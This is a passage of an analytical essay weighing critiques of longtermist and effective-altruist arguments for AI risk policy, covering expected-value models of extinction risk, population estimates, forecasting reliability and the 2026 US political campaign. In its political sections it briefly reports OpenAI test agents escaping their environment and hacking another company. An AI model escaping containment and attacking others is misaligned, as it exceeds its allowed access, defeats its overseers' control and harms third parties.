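Müller and Spielkamp, who approach the argument from human rights, accept that future people matter and that long-term risks deserve attention, but they object to the calculation. They write that once someone multiplies even a 1% chance of extinction by an almost endless line of future generations, no injury to people alive now can outweigh the result, and officials can dismiss the rights of the living as unimportant. They also complain that the probabilities come from polls of experts about events without precedent, and that stating them to decimal places conceals how little anyone knows.

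Much of this is fair, but two points need correcting. Greaves and MacAskill use finite numbers when they compare AI safety with malaria nets, and even the smallest gives AI safety a large advantage, so strong longtermists don't need infinite generations. Müller and Spielkamp also write that expected utility theory ideally works with observed frequencies, such as those of coin flips, but the statistician Leonard Savage built a version in 1954 specifically for subjective degrees of belief. The weakness of expert polls is that the experts' beliefs may be badly informed, which no theorem about how to use beliefs can fix.

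Their charge of "technological determinism" is less convincing. They say that proponents treat human-level AI as inevitable, so that citizens may ask only how to align it, not whether to build it. That description fits company leaders who announce its arrival, but not Eliezer Yudkowsky. They cite him as a pessimistic determinist for an essay in which he demanded that governments shut AI development down, but that demand assumes development can be stopped.

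Müller and Spielkamp's better objection is that such calculations leave out some dangers. Violations of human rights may weaken democracy, weak democracies may fail to cooperate, and countries that cannot cooperate may fail to deal with a threat to everyone. They think this chain is about as plausible a route to collapse as misaligned AI, and suspect that it gets less attention because it is harder to model, though they concede that establishing such a bias would take empirical research. A total utilitarian should welcome the objection, because it gives her another risk to include in her calculations but no reason to abandon them.

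The fundamental disagreement is over rights. Müller and Spielkamp hold that no amount of benefit elsewhere can outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights. This objection to adding up wellbeing would stand even if everyone agreed on the probability of extinction.

They also think the emphasis on extinction suits the companies, because it points to risks that "don't threaten current business models". That looked right for a while, but OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, and The Economist notes that OpenAI scrapped the release of its latest model in September 2026 after tests suggested it was too dangerous. The political part of the charge has held up even less well. In 2025 Müller and Spielkamp described longtermism and effective altruism as well aligned with Silicon Valley's ambitions and with allied political activity, "especially from the current US administration", but within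 a year that administration was denouncing effective altruism by name.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies discrimination by AI systems, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, argue in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024) that the race to build human-level AI grew out of a family of ideologies that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace this family back to the twentieth-century eugenics movement. They also argue that the people who promise utopia and the people who warn of doom share most of their assumptions, and that both help to build the technology while workers, artists and minorities are harmed. Torres has argued separately that longtermism makes present suffering look trivial next to an enormous future.

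An idea's origins are weak evidence of whether it is true. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who founded much of modern statistics, were eugenicists, and nobody rejects the correlation coefficient for that reason. Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that does not depend on history. Engineers test a bridge or a drug against a stated purpose, but a system that is supposed to do everything has no such purpose, so nobody can specify the tests that would show it to be safe. Gebru and Torres therefore recommend building AI for narrow, well-defined tasks. If lawmakers took that advice, they would restrict the most general systems more tightly than SB 1047 would have, and they could justify doing so without estimating the risk of extinction.

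In *Against 'Effective Altruism'* (2021), the philosopher Alice Crary argues that effective altruists go wrong by trying to judge the world from no particular standpoint, which leads them to favour whatever benefits they can measure from there. In her view, they overlook injustices that are built into institutions and that only political movements can remove. She extends this criticism to the far future in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), where she argues that concern for humanity's ultimate potential draws attention away from the social causes of today's disasters.

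The complaint about measurement applies better to malaria nets than to AI, because AI safety work is notoriously hard to measure and much of it is political. Crary's doubt about the neutral standpoint is a more fundamental objection, because a total utilitarian cannot add up everyone's wellbeing without adopting such a standpoint. But this doubt does little to weaken the case for regulating AI for the sake of one's own community.

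### Objections from inside the field

When Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp published *Democratising Risk* in 2021, they worked at centres that studied existential risk in Oxford and Cambridge. They thought research on global catastrophes was vital but that their colleagues were doing it badly.

Cremer and Kemp called the field's dominant outlook the "techno-utopian approach" and identified three beliefs behind it: that humanity should use technology to transcend its present limits, that total utilitarianism is roughly correct, and that the far future matters most. These beliefs shape even how the field defines its subject. Many people would call it a success if humanity lived contentedly on Earth for another million years without ever settling space or greatly extending its powers. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe can include that future, because humanity would have fallen permanently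 short of its potential. Cremer and Kemp objected that a small and unrepresentative group had built its own idea of a good future into what looked like a neutral study of risk.

Cremer and Kemp also argued that researchers assigned arbitrary categories and weak numbers to dangers, and ignored established techniques of risk assessment, which examine people's exposure and vulnerability as well as the hazards themselves. They feared that a government that believed everything was at stake might do great harm with worldwide surveillance, which Bostrom had discussed as a way to stop anyone from building a civilisation-ending weapon. In an account published with the paper, Cremer wrote that she and Kemp had lost friends and collaborators in arguments over whether to publish it, partly because some feared for their institutions' funding. If researchers are afraid of losing money from a few donors,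 their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

Cremer and Kemp proposed separating research on how humanity might go extinct from the ethics of why that would be bad, bringing in people with other values, and giving the public a say in what to do. A government could adopt all of these proposals and still spend heavily on preventing an AI catastrophe.

### The campaign of autumn 2026

These debates became a matter of party politics in September 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and hacked another company. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that its researchers believed AI might kill everyone before the end of the decade. Three days later, Amodei called for slower development. Singer presents these events as the background to the administration's anger.

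Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, reported that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. President Trump told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that "the robots will not be taking over" and that the whole thing was a hoax, as Scribner reports. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X above a promise that the country would stay "AI DOMINANT". Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, called effective altruist ideology "dangerous" and "pretty dystopian". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the movement "defective altruism" and accused its adherents of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm the United States military into submission". His complaint has little to do with extinction and fits the administration's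 feud with Anthropic, which had refused to let the armed forces use its models for some purposes.

A memo then began to circulate in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, report that it was written by a political adviser to Trump who works outside the White House. He claimed that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". He named Amodei as one of the movement's builders and mentioned the family tie between Anthropic and Open Philanthropy. Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who used to run the foundation. Both Amodeis deny that they are effective altruists.

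The most developed criticism from Trump's side comes from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring profile, quotes him as saying in May 2025 that loss of control and mass unemployment were "legitimate things to worry about" but "hyped up to a level that there's simply no evidence for". That October he accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or shaping rules to protect established companies from competitors. In August 2026 he attacked a proposal for a body that would test models before release, predicting that companies would wait in line like drivers at a licensing office and that China would win.

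Fortune (2025) reported that in November 2025 he also blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that he said wealthy effective altruists had funded. He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had documented hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a moratorium and argued that a small group of donors supplied much of their funding.

Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir, compared AI safety with Marxism-Leninism. He wrote on X that the old vanguard claimed to know the inevitable course of history, while the new one claims to know humanity's probable course. He concluded, as quoted in ABC Color, that in both cases an enlightened few want to restrict everyone else for their own good. On the left, Gyauch-Lewis's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (2026) accused Silicon Valley's elite of embracing the movement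 because it justified their hoarding of wealth.

### Arguments and attacks on people

Some of these critics make several of the five complaints about the "made-up 1%", and others make none:

| Critic | Which of the five complaints | What else the critic claims |
|---|---|---|
| Ball | Nobody knows which actions help; people trust their intuitions too much; partly, that one should not impose guesses on others | Early rules lock in mistakes |
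| Müller and Spielkamp | The probabilities have no basis; huge stakes swamp everything else; governments need democratic grounds | Totals cannot outweigh basic rights |
| Gebru and Torres | Huge stakes swamp everything else (Torres) | Nobody can test an all-purpose system for safety |
| Crary | Huge stakes swamp everything else | A neutral standpoint hides injustice |
| Cremer and Kemp | The probabilities have no basis; remedies may do harm; governments need democratic grounds | The field's definitions assume one idea of a good future |
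| Narayanan and Kapoor | All five | |
| Sacks | The probabilities have no basis; regulation would backfire | Anthropic wants rules that shut out rivals |
| Sankar | Adherents are too sure; they may not restrict others on such grounds | |
| Gyauch-Lewis | None | The movement serves the rich |
| Trump | None | The risk is a hoax |
| The memo's author | None | Citizens, families and the living come first |

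Trump's statement that AI will not take over is a forecast that puts the probability at or near zero. Anyone who demands a method behind Hubinger's 10% should also demand one behind Trump's forecast.

The memo contains insults and one moral argument, which Compact's *misanthropic altruism* states more carefully. The argument is that people love and owe duties to those near them, and that effective altruists treat this as a defect. Someone who agrees can reject the calculation with trillions of future lives and still have reason to fear extinction for her compatriots' sake. About 340 million people live in the United States, so a 1% chance of extinction means 3.4 million American deaths in expectation.

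Sacks's predictions about delay and competition deserve an answer on their merits, since a testing body could well be slow. His statement that there was "no evidence" is harder to defend after the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped their tests and attacked another company. That is far from human extinction, but it is an example of developers losing control of an AI system.

The charges about money and motive matter more than logicians usually admit. Funding doesn't affect whether a proof is valid, but an extinction estimate rests largely on the judgement of the person who gives it, so it is reasonable to ask who pays that person. If one donor funds a hundred organisations, their agreement should not count as a hundred independent opinions. But a reader who stops trusting a source should return to what she believed before hearing its estimate, which may not be that the risk is zero.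 She should also discount Nvidia's reassurances, since the company profits from selling AI chips.

Critics also disagree about the motive for warning of extinction. Müller and Spielkamp think such talk helps companies avoid accountability, while Sacks thinks Anthropic uses it to bring about regulation. Both could be right about different companies, but one company can hardly use the same warning to do both well.

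The movement has mostly replied that its opponents misdescribe it. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that its ideas are "just strange enough" for people to misread them. He added that global health had for years received much more of the movement's money than AI, according to Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). Singer, who at first took the Pentagon's slogan for satire, cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that the $2.6 billion it has directed to its recommended charities will save more than 340,000 lives. These figures answer the charge that effective altruists don't care about living people, but not the question of whether anyone's estimate of AI risk is sound. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #189*, regards the whole campaign as an attempt to discredit AI safety by attacking the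 people associated with it.

The Economist thought effective altruism "admirable, but dangerous". It credited effective altruists with foreseeing AI's rapid progress and observed that many recent incidents resembled scenarios they had blogged about years earlier. But it argued that nobody can weigh up gigantic sums that depend on uncertain populations, discount rates and technologies, and that in such sums even a small chance of extinction outweighs the needs of the living. It worried most about power, because some effective altruists in Silicon Valley seem to believe that only they can be trusted with the technology, and people who think they act for trillions may stop listening to their neighbours. Forecasters who predicted AI's progress well deserve some attention when they warn of its dangers, but their record doesn't give them the authority to decide for everyone else.

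The campaign does not seem to have reassured the public. Nolan and Forlini cite a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans said that AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Some of Trump's supporters also disagree with him. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that more than 60 people loyal to Trump, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, signed a letter asking him to examine and approve the most powerful models before their release. The newspaper links Humans First, the group behind the letter, to effective altruists, but Bannon is not a utilitarian, and nationalists can have their own reasons for wanting dangerous AI models inspected.

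According to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026), Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections and take control on 3 January 2027. In late November, Democratic members were asking questions that can be answered without estimating the chance of extinction, including how Google treats schools that turn off its AI, what surveillance work homeland security contractors do, and how Nvidia's chips had reached China.

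## How large and how good the far future is expected to be

Greaves and MacAskill's comparison of AI safety with malaria nets depends on how many people will live in the future. They drew on Newberry's *How many lives does the future hold?* (2021), which multiplies the number of centuries humanity might last by the number of lives its territory could support per century.

Newberry started his estimate for Earth with natural dangers. Humans have already lasted so long that natural causes probably have less than a 1 in 87,000 chance of wiping them out in any given year, and a typical mammal species lasts between one and ten million years. He assumed that humanity would last a million years. If the population stays at about 11 billion, the level the United Nations projected for 2100, there will be roughly 10¹⁴ future lives, a thousand times as many as have been lived so far.

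If people settle space, Newberry expects energy to limit their numbers. The Sun gives out about two billion times as much power as sustains life on Earth, which could support around 2 × 10¹⁹ people. Conscious machines would need less. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so if digital minds were equally efficient, 1% of the Sun's output could run some 10²³ of them at once. His estimates, to the nearest power of ten, are:

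| Territory | Biological lives | Digital lives |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10²⁷ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10³⁶ | 10⁴⁵ |

Suppose someone thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that humanity will settle the Solar System and otherwise expects it to stay on Earth, with no digital minds in either case. Her expected number of future lives is 0.999999 × 10¹⁴ + 0.000001 × 10²⁷, or about 10²¹. That is ten million times the figure for Earth alone, and nearly all of it comes from a scenario she is almost certain will not happen.

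### Are the numbers arbitrary?

Some of the inputs to these estimates are plainly arbitrary. Newberry took humanity's average lifespan in the Solar System to be 2.5 billion years because he treated every duration between one million and five billion years as equally likely. The average would have been about 590 million years if he had spread the probability evenly over orders of magnitude. But a factor of four hardly matters when the estimates differ by factors of trillions. The probability of space settlement matters far more, and nobody has data to estimate it from.

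Newberry replies that dismissing the larger scenarios also takes confidence. The Solar System scenario would add fewer expected lives than the Earth scenario only if its probability were below one in ten trillion. He thinks a probability that low is overconfident, because no known law of physics rules the scenario out and people have already sent probes into interstellar space. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, adds that no evidence can change the mind of someone who starts with a probability of zero.

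That is a good reason to think the probability isn't zero, but it doesn't show that the probability is as high as one in a million. Newberry's scenario requires people to fill the Solar System to capacity, and we can infer little from the laws of physics about whether they would want to. A reader who can't tell whether the probability is one in a thousand or one in a trillion has estimates of the expected population that differ by a factor of a billion.

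The physicist Brandon Carter's "doomsday argument" is a reason to expect a future with relatively few people. If our place in the birth order of everyone who will ever live is random, there is a 90% chance that we are not in the first tenth. About 100 billion people have been born so far, so there would be a 90% chance that the total will be below a trillion. Newberry answers that our existence may itself be evidence of a large population, because the more people there are, the likelier it is that we are among them. On some accounts, this exactly cancels the doomsday argument. Even if the doomsday argument holds, it does not make the expected number of people small. It makes a future ten times as large only ten times less likely, so each larger scenario adds as much to the expected number as the one before, and the sum has no limit.

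### Constant danger

Multiplying a population by a million years assumes that humanity survives that long. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) asked what the future is worth if existential risk never goes away. He accepted total utilitarianism and expected value for the sake of argument, and extended a model developed by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski.

Let *v* be the value of a century of human life and *r* the risk of extinction in each century. A century counts only if humanity survives to the end of it, so the future is worth:

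V = *v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

Now suppose that people cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leave later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by *f* × *r*. Survival brings this century's *v* plus the same future again, which together come to *v* ÷ *r*. The gain is therefore:

(*f* × *r*) × (*v* ÷ *r*) = *f* × *v*

The risk cancels out. Halving it shows how:

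- At 20% a century, the future is worth 4*v* and surviving this century is worth 5*v*. Halving the risk raises the chance of survival from 80% to 90%, and 0.1 × 5*v* = 0.5*v*.
- At 0.1% a century, the future is worth 999*v* and surviving this century is worth 1,000*v*. Halving the risk raises the chance of survival from 99.9% to 99.95%, and 0.0005 × 1,000*v* = 0.5*v*.

If a pessimist is right that the risk of extinction is high, halving it is more likely to prevent extinction, but survival is worth less, because something else will probably kill everyone soon afterwards. Cutting the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, instead of a fixed fraction, is worth less the higher the risk is. A cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth *v* when the risk is 0.1%, and 0.005*v* when it is 20%.

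Half a century of human life is still about five billion lives, if each century holds ten billion. But the result shrinks Greaves and MacAskill's figures. They assumed that $100 spent on AI safety cuts the risk of catastrophe by one in a trillion, which saves 100 lives in expectation if the future holds 10¹⁴. If the total risk from all causes stays at 20% a century, surviving this century is worth only 50 billion lives, and the same $100 saves 0.05 lives, about twice as many as $100 spent on malaria nets. If the risk stays at 0.1% a century, the $100 saves ten lives.

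Thorstad also let later centuries become more valuable, as they would if populations grew. Suppose the tenth century from now is worth a hundred times as much as this one, the twentieth four hundred times, and so on. Halving this century's risk is then worth 22.5*v* if the risk is a constant 20% per century, and about a million *v* if it is 0.1%. Growth therefore strengthens the case for reducing risk mainly for people who think the risk is small. Without growth, halving the risk in every century is worth only 5*v* if it starts at 20%.

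### A time of perils

Reducing this century's risk is worth far more if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.001% in every later century. A world at the lower risk is worth 99,999*v*, so getting through this century is worth 100,000*v*, counting the *v* from this century itself. Halving this century's risk still raises the chance of survival by 0.1, but the gain is now 10,000*v*, which is 20,000 times the gain when the danger was permanent.

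The astronomer Carl Sagan called such a dangerous passage a "time of perils". For pessimists to claim astronomical value, it has to be short and the safety that follows has to be nearly complete. Thorstad's formula gives these values for halving this century's risk:

| Centuries at 20% risk | Later risk of 1% | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10*v* | 100*v* | 10,000*v* |
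| 10 | 1.8*v* | 14*v* | 1,300*v* |
| 20 | 0.6*v* | 1.9*v* | 145*v* |
| 50 | 0.5*v* | 0.5*v* | 0.7*v* |

A risk of 0.001% a century is about a tenth of Ord's estimate for natural causes alone, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. To be this safe, a civilisation would have to control most natural dangers as well as those from its own inventions.

Thorstad doubts that such safety is coming. Pessimists think this century is dangerous because people have invented new means of destruction, and later centuries will bring more inventions. Thorstad examines three reasons for expecting the risk to fall anyway.

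Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser. Ord compares humanity to a young person who has yet to acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad thinks this lacks detail and estimates how much unity could achieve. If a country with 5% of the world's people came to care about everyone, it would have twenty times as many people to protect and might take extinction twenty times as seriously, which is far less than the argument requires.

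Leopold Aschenbrenner made an economic argument in 2020 that people should spend a growing share of their income on safety as they get richer, because each extra purchase adds less to their lives and they have more to lose. In his model, risk rises for a time and then falls towards zero. Thorstad thinks this is probably the best of the arguments, but objects that consumption drives the risk in the model, while the dangers that worry pessimists most come from new technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too, because a system that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also steer one towards it. The model also assumes that societies divide their spending optimally, but in practice each country would prefer to let others pay for protection that benefits everyone.

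The third hope is that people will settle other planets, so that no single disaster can reach them all. Settlement would protect well against asteroids. Thorstad questions whether a few colonists on Mars would stop an AI system that had taken over Earth, and whether settlement would prevent an engineered disease from travelling between planets with people. Colonies many light years apart would be better protected, but they are millennia away, and at a 20% risk per century humanity would almost certainly not survive that long.

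### Would aligned AI bring lasting safety?

In a footnote, Thorstad set aside the possibility that matters most to the AI debate, which is that advanced AI might itself end the time of perils. Bostrom has discussed one way this could happen, in which AI puts civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other danger. If an AI system shared human goals and was far better than people at spotting an engineered plague and developing a cure, more technology need not mean more danger, and AI would make this century exceptional as well as risky.

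Bentham's Bulldog argues that one doesn't have to think this likely. He supposes a 10% chance that near-total safety is possible at all, and a 10% chance that humanity, after escaping one catastrophe, would reach it before another struck. Together these cut the value of preventing extinction by a factor of 100, which he thinks makes little difference when the stakes are so large. Thorstad's model supports this. If surviving this century brings a 1% chance of a world at 0.001% risk and a 99% chance of staying at 20%, halving the present risk is worth about 100*v*, two hundred times what it would be worth if the danger were permanent. Thorstad's objections would defeat the argument only if they showed that the time of perils is extremely improbable, and they show at most that it is unlikely.

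But this is a different argument from the one advocates began with. A commenter on the post argued that the case now needs a technology powerful enough to remove all other risks and people who use it well, in addition to a large future population. The commenter thought this would put off many people, including funders and anyone who doubts that superintelligence is possible. There is also a political difficulty, because an authority that could, for millions of years, stop anyone anywhere from building a dangerous weapon would have to be both unshakeable and good. It would have much the same powers as a permanent tyranny, which itself counts as an existential catastrophe.

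### Thorstad's list of mistakes

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, looked for the same problem in published calculations. *Ethics* published the paper the following year as *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*.

Thorstad begins with Bostrom's claim that cutting the risk of extinction by 10⁻⁸ is worth 100 million lives, which relies on humanity lasting a billion years, or ten million centuries. He objects that this treats the risk over the whole billion years as if one generation could change it. For humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting that long, the risk in each century must be below about two in a million, roughly 100,000 times lower than the 15–20% that many longtermists estimate for this century. The seemingly tiny reduction would therefore require an enormous improvement that every generation kept up, and no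 generation could make the next one do so.

Whether Bostrom's arithmetic is right depends on how safe humanity will be after the present danger passes. If later centuries are almost perfectly safe, a 10⁻⁸ cut in this century's risk does save about 100 million lives in expectation, but Bostrom should have stated that assumption.

Thorstad also criticises calculations that treat one danger as if it were the only one. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated that spending $250 billion to reduce the risk from engineered and natural diseases by 1% would, on their most favourable figures, save a year of life for as little as 12.5 cents. When Thorstad added other dangers, for a total risk of 20% a century, and counted only the effect on this century's risk, the cost rose to at least $250 per year of life, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities. With a total risk of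 1%, it would be $50 or less on the same favourable figures, so here too the case for prevention is stronger if the world is otherwise fairly safe.

His last complaint is that longtermists count how many people a place could hold instead of how many are likely to be born there. Women now have about 2.3 children on average, down from more than five in 1965. In most rich countries, they have too few to keep the population steady. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculated that if the world average settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures for cost and risk, $100 spent on AI safety would then save 0.02 to 0.03 future lives, about as many lives as $100 spent on malaria nets would save.

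Even if humanity settles space, the case for preventing extinction depends on the risk of extinction staying low. The philosopher Christian Tarsney compared prevention with an ordinary health programme, assuming that humanity would eventually spread at a tenth of the speed of light. He found that prevention was better value for money as long as the risk stayed below about 1.3% a century. Thorstad assumed instead that each colony would take a thousand years to become crowded enough to send out settlers, which lowered the threshold to about 0.15%.

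Bentham's Bulldog replies, as before, that if there is a 1% chance that people will try to create as many happy lives as possible, low birth rates reduce the expected population by a factor of 100 at most. He argues that this hardly matters if the starting estimate is 10⁵² possible lives. He concedes that someone who starts from a much lower number, and has other doubts about longtermism, might reasonably change their mind after reading Thorstad.

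The projection of 20 to 30 billion is a long extrapolation, since it requires birth rates to stay low until hardly anyone is left. Some demographers would not forecast population more than about 30 years ahead, according to a report by the American National Academies cited in *Axiological Cluelessness* (Kruus, 2025). The projection is still useful because it shows that a peaceful future without catastrophe could contain relatively few people.

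### Would the future be worth having?

All these calculations treat an average future life as good. In a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Kruus asks what follows if nobody can know that. He distinguishes a weak form of ignorance, in which people know something but should adjust their calculations for doubt, from a strong form, in which the evidence that the distant future is good exactly balances the evidence that it is bad. Under the strong form, the far future adds nothing to the expected value of preventing extinction, and Kruus finds that most work to prevent extinction does less good per dollar than some global health charities.

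Kruus grants that life expectancy has risen and that people have come to care about a wider circle of others, but he doubts that we can learn anything from such trends about the world thousands or millions of years from now. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studied political and economic forecasts for twenty years, found that experts' accuracy fell towards chance when they predicted about five years ahead. Kruus also uses the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that history depends on what people discover, and that nobody can know a discovery before it is made.

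This evidence supports the weak form better than the strong one. We can fail to predict elections and still know that people will keep trying to avoid pain, which is some reason to expect more good than bad. The strong form also requires the expected good and bad to balance exactly. If the only possibilities are a good future and an equally large bad one, and the good one has a 51% chance, the far future is worth 2% of what it would be if it were sure to be good. On Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, $100 spent on AI safety then saves the equivalent of two lives instead of 100, which is still 80 times as many as nets save. But if there is also a constant 20% risk of extinction, the figure falls to about 0.01, less than half of what nets save, so the two doubts together lower the estimate much more than either does alone.

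Suffering may also count for more than happiness. In the essay series *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) personally estimates that it deserves four to ten times the weight, after allowing for disagreement among moral theories. At those weights, if the bad future contained as much suffering as the good one contained happiness, the good one would need to be at least 80% likely for the gamble to break even. MacAskill expects people to create bad things less often than they pass up chances to create good ones. Partly for that reason, he suspects that making good futures better is generally a higher priority than preventing vast amounts of suffering, though he is far from certain. *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, an essay published by the Sentience Institute, urges humanity to make sure the future is worth living in before spreading into space. Its author had raised the question with many longtermists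 in effective altruism, and most had never explicitly considered it.

MacAskill argues that preventing extinction may leave most of the possible value unrealised, even if the future is good. Suppose, using numbers he says are close to his own views, that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and that a surviving future would be 10% as good as the best one people could feasibly achieve. Removing all the risk would add 20 percentage points of survival to a future worth 10%, a gain of 2% of the best feasible value. Making the future as good as feasible, with the risk unchanged, would add 80% × 90%, or 72%. Raising the quality of a surviving future from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk of extinction this century.

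MacAskill adds that a world that only just escapes extinction is probably badly coordinated or otherwise fragile, so the futures saved by preventing extinction may be worse than average. The 10% figure is a guess about outcomes that nobody can yet describe. He says we should assume that we have almost no idea what the best futures would look like. He therefore recommends keeping many options open and making major decisions carefully, rather than designing a utopia now. His suggestions include preventing anyone from using advanced AI to seize power and working out what rights digital minds should have.

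Even someone who suspects that the future will be bad has every reason to work on making it better. But continuing extinction risk reduces the value of this work as much as it reduces the value of preventing extinction. If the risk stays at 20% a century and *v* is the value of one century, the future has an expected value of 4*v*. Making every century a quarter better is then worth 0.25 × 4*v*, or *v*, exactly as much as removing this century's risk entirely. The improvement must also last. MacAskill argues that lasting improvements are possible, but regards the difficulty of achieving them as the strongest objection to his view. He therefore puts improving the future in the same range of priority as ensuring survival, and is not confident that it ranks higher.

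## Whether the probability of AI catastrophe can be estimated

Greaves and MacAskill's comparison with malaria nets depends on the probability of AI catastrophe, as does any estimate of how many lives a law would save. Greaves and MacAskill used 0.1% for the coming century, while Ord's figure was 10%. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can estimate this probability reliably enough to guide a government.

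### Past cases, theory and personal judgement

A forecaster can start by counting events in a reference class, a group of similar past events. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that choosing a reference class always takes some intuition. Coin tosses require little, car accidents a bit more and political upheavals a good deal. Greece would have been the first country to leave the euro, for example, but Tetlock pointed out that a forecaster could group its exit with failed negotiations or with countries' withdrawals from international agreements. For human extinction caused by AI, people have tried the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or whether its makers will lose control of it, and the risk mostly depends on those two questions.

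A good theory can replace past cases in estimating a probability. In a Conan Doyle story, Sherlock Holmes says he has exactly a two-thirds chance of catching a suspect that night. He can be so precise because he has worked out that the man is searching for a jewel hidden in one of six busts of Napoleon, and the only thing Holmes doesn't know is which bust. AI forecasters have no comparable theory. Some have tried to calculate how much computing power a human-level system would need by assuming that it must perform as many operations as a human brain, and by assuming a figure for the brain. Even if both assumptions were right, the calculation would not show whether people could control the system.

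The remaining basis for an estimate is the forecaster's own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting figures "feelings dressed up as numbers". In their view, judgement isn't a separate source of knowledge, because a good hunch must rest on past cases or a theory, even if the forecaster can't put that basis into words. She is in effect asking people to trust her without an explanation, which might be reasonable if she has often been right before.

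### A forecaster who never goes below 1%

Tournament organisers use scoring rules to measure how accurate forecasters have been. One common rule, the Brier score, counts an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, then squares the difference between that number and the forecast probability, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens (0.2²) and 0.64 if it doesn't (0.8²).

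Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer different sets of questions. The true probabilities of the events are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them all. F always reports the true probability. G does the same, except that G reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower than that. For an event with a one-in-a-million chance, G's estimate is too high by a factor of 10,000.

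F is clearly the better forecaster, but Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that F would need about a trillion forecasts to have a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score, or about a hundred million under the logarithmic score, another common rule. If an event has a true chance of 0.5% and G says 1%, G loses on average an extra (0.01 − 0.005)², or 0.000025 points. Whether a single 80% forecast comes true makes a difference of 0.6 points, which is 24,000 times as much. Since only one question in a hundred concerns an event rare enough for F and G to forecast it differently, luck on the ordinary questions almost completely hides G's error. A person could therefore have an excellent record on elections and still exaggerate the probability of rare disasters by orders of magnitude.

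These figures are so large because F and G answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, luck on the ordinary questions would affect both equally and cancel out, and a similar calculation shows that roughly 100,000 questions would be enough. An examiner who looked only at rare events would need even fewer. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, she has probably been exaggerating, because if her figures were accurate, there was only a 5% chance that none would happen. An examiner can therefore sometimes detect exaggeration, but needs hundreds of rare events whose outcomes are known soon.

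Even then, a forecaster with a good record on rare floods or coups might be bad at forecasting AI extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of an election expert who announces that aliens will land within a year. Her record would persuade nobody, because elections are too unlike alien landings. This objection seems stronger than the one about F and G.

No one can score a forecast of extinction after the event. Researchers have instead tried "reciprocal scoring", which rewards forecasters for predicting one another's answers, and it worked as well as ordinary scoring for questions such as the effects of Covid policies. Narayanan and Kapoor think it will fail where evidence is scarce, because forecasters who want to match each other can copy the last published median.

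They also argue that scoring rules push estimates up. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives an event a 0% chance receives an infinite penalty if it happens, so they think anyone who is unsure should lean towards the top of her range. Strictly, as they explain in a note, she gets the best expected score by reporting the average of the range. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million should report about 0.5%. This is the correct figure to use in an expected-value calculation, though it may look inflated, so a government making such a calculation has no reason to object to it.

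Narayanan and Kapoor do see a use for forecasts of AI milestones, such as its effects on jobs, because people can check them within a few years. Their later paper *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet and rejects treating it as a separate, superintelligent species. Narayanan told Mounk in Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* that existential threats are valid concerns and that he is glad people research them. But he expects so many bottlenecks between better AI and its large effects that those effects will take decades. This is also a forecast, and it relies on history in much the way that he and Kapoor say an extinction forecast can't.

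### The tournament of 2022

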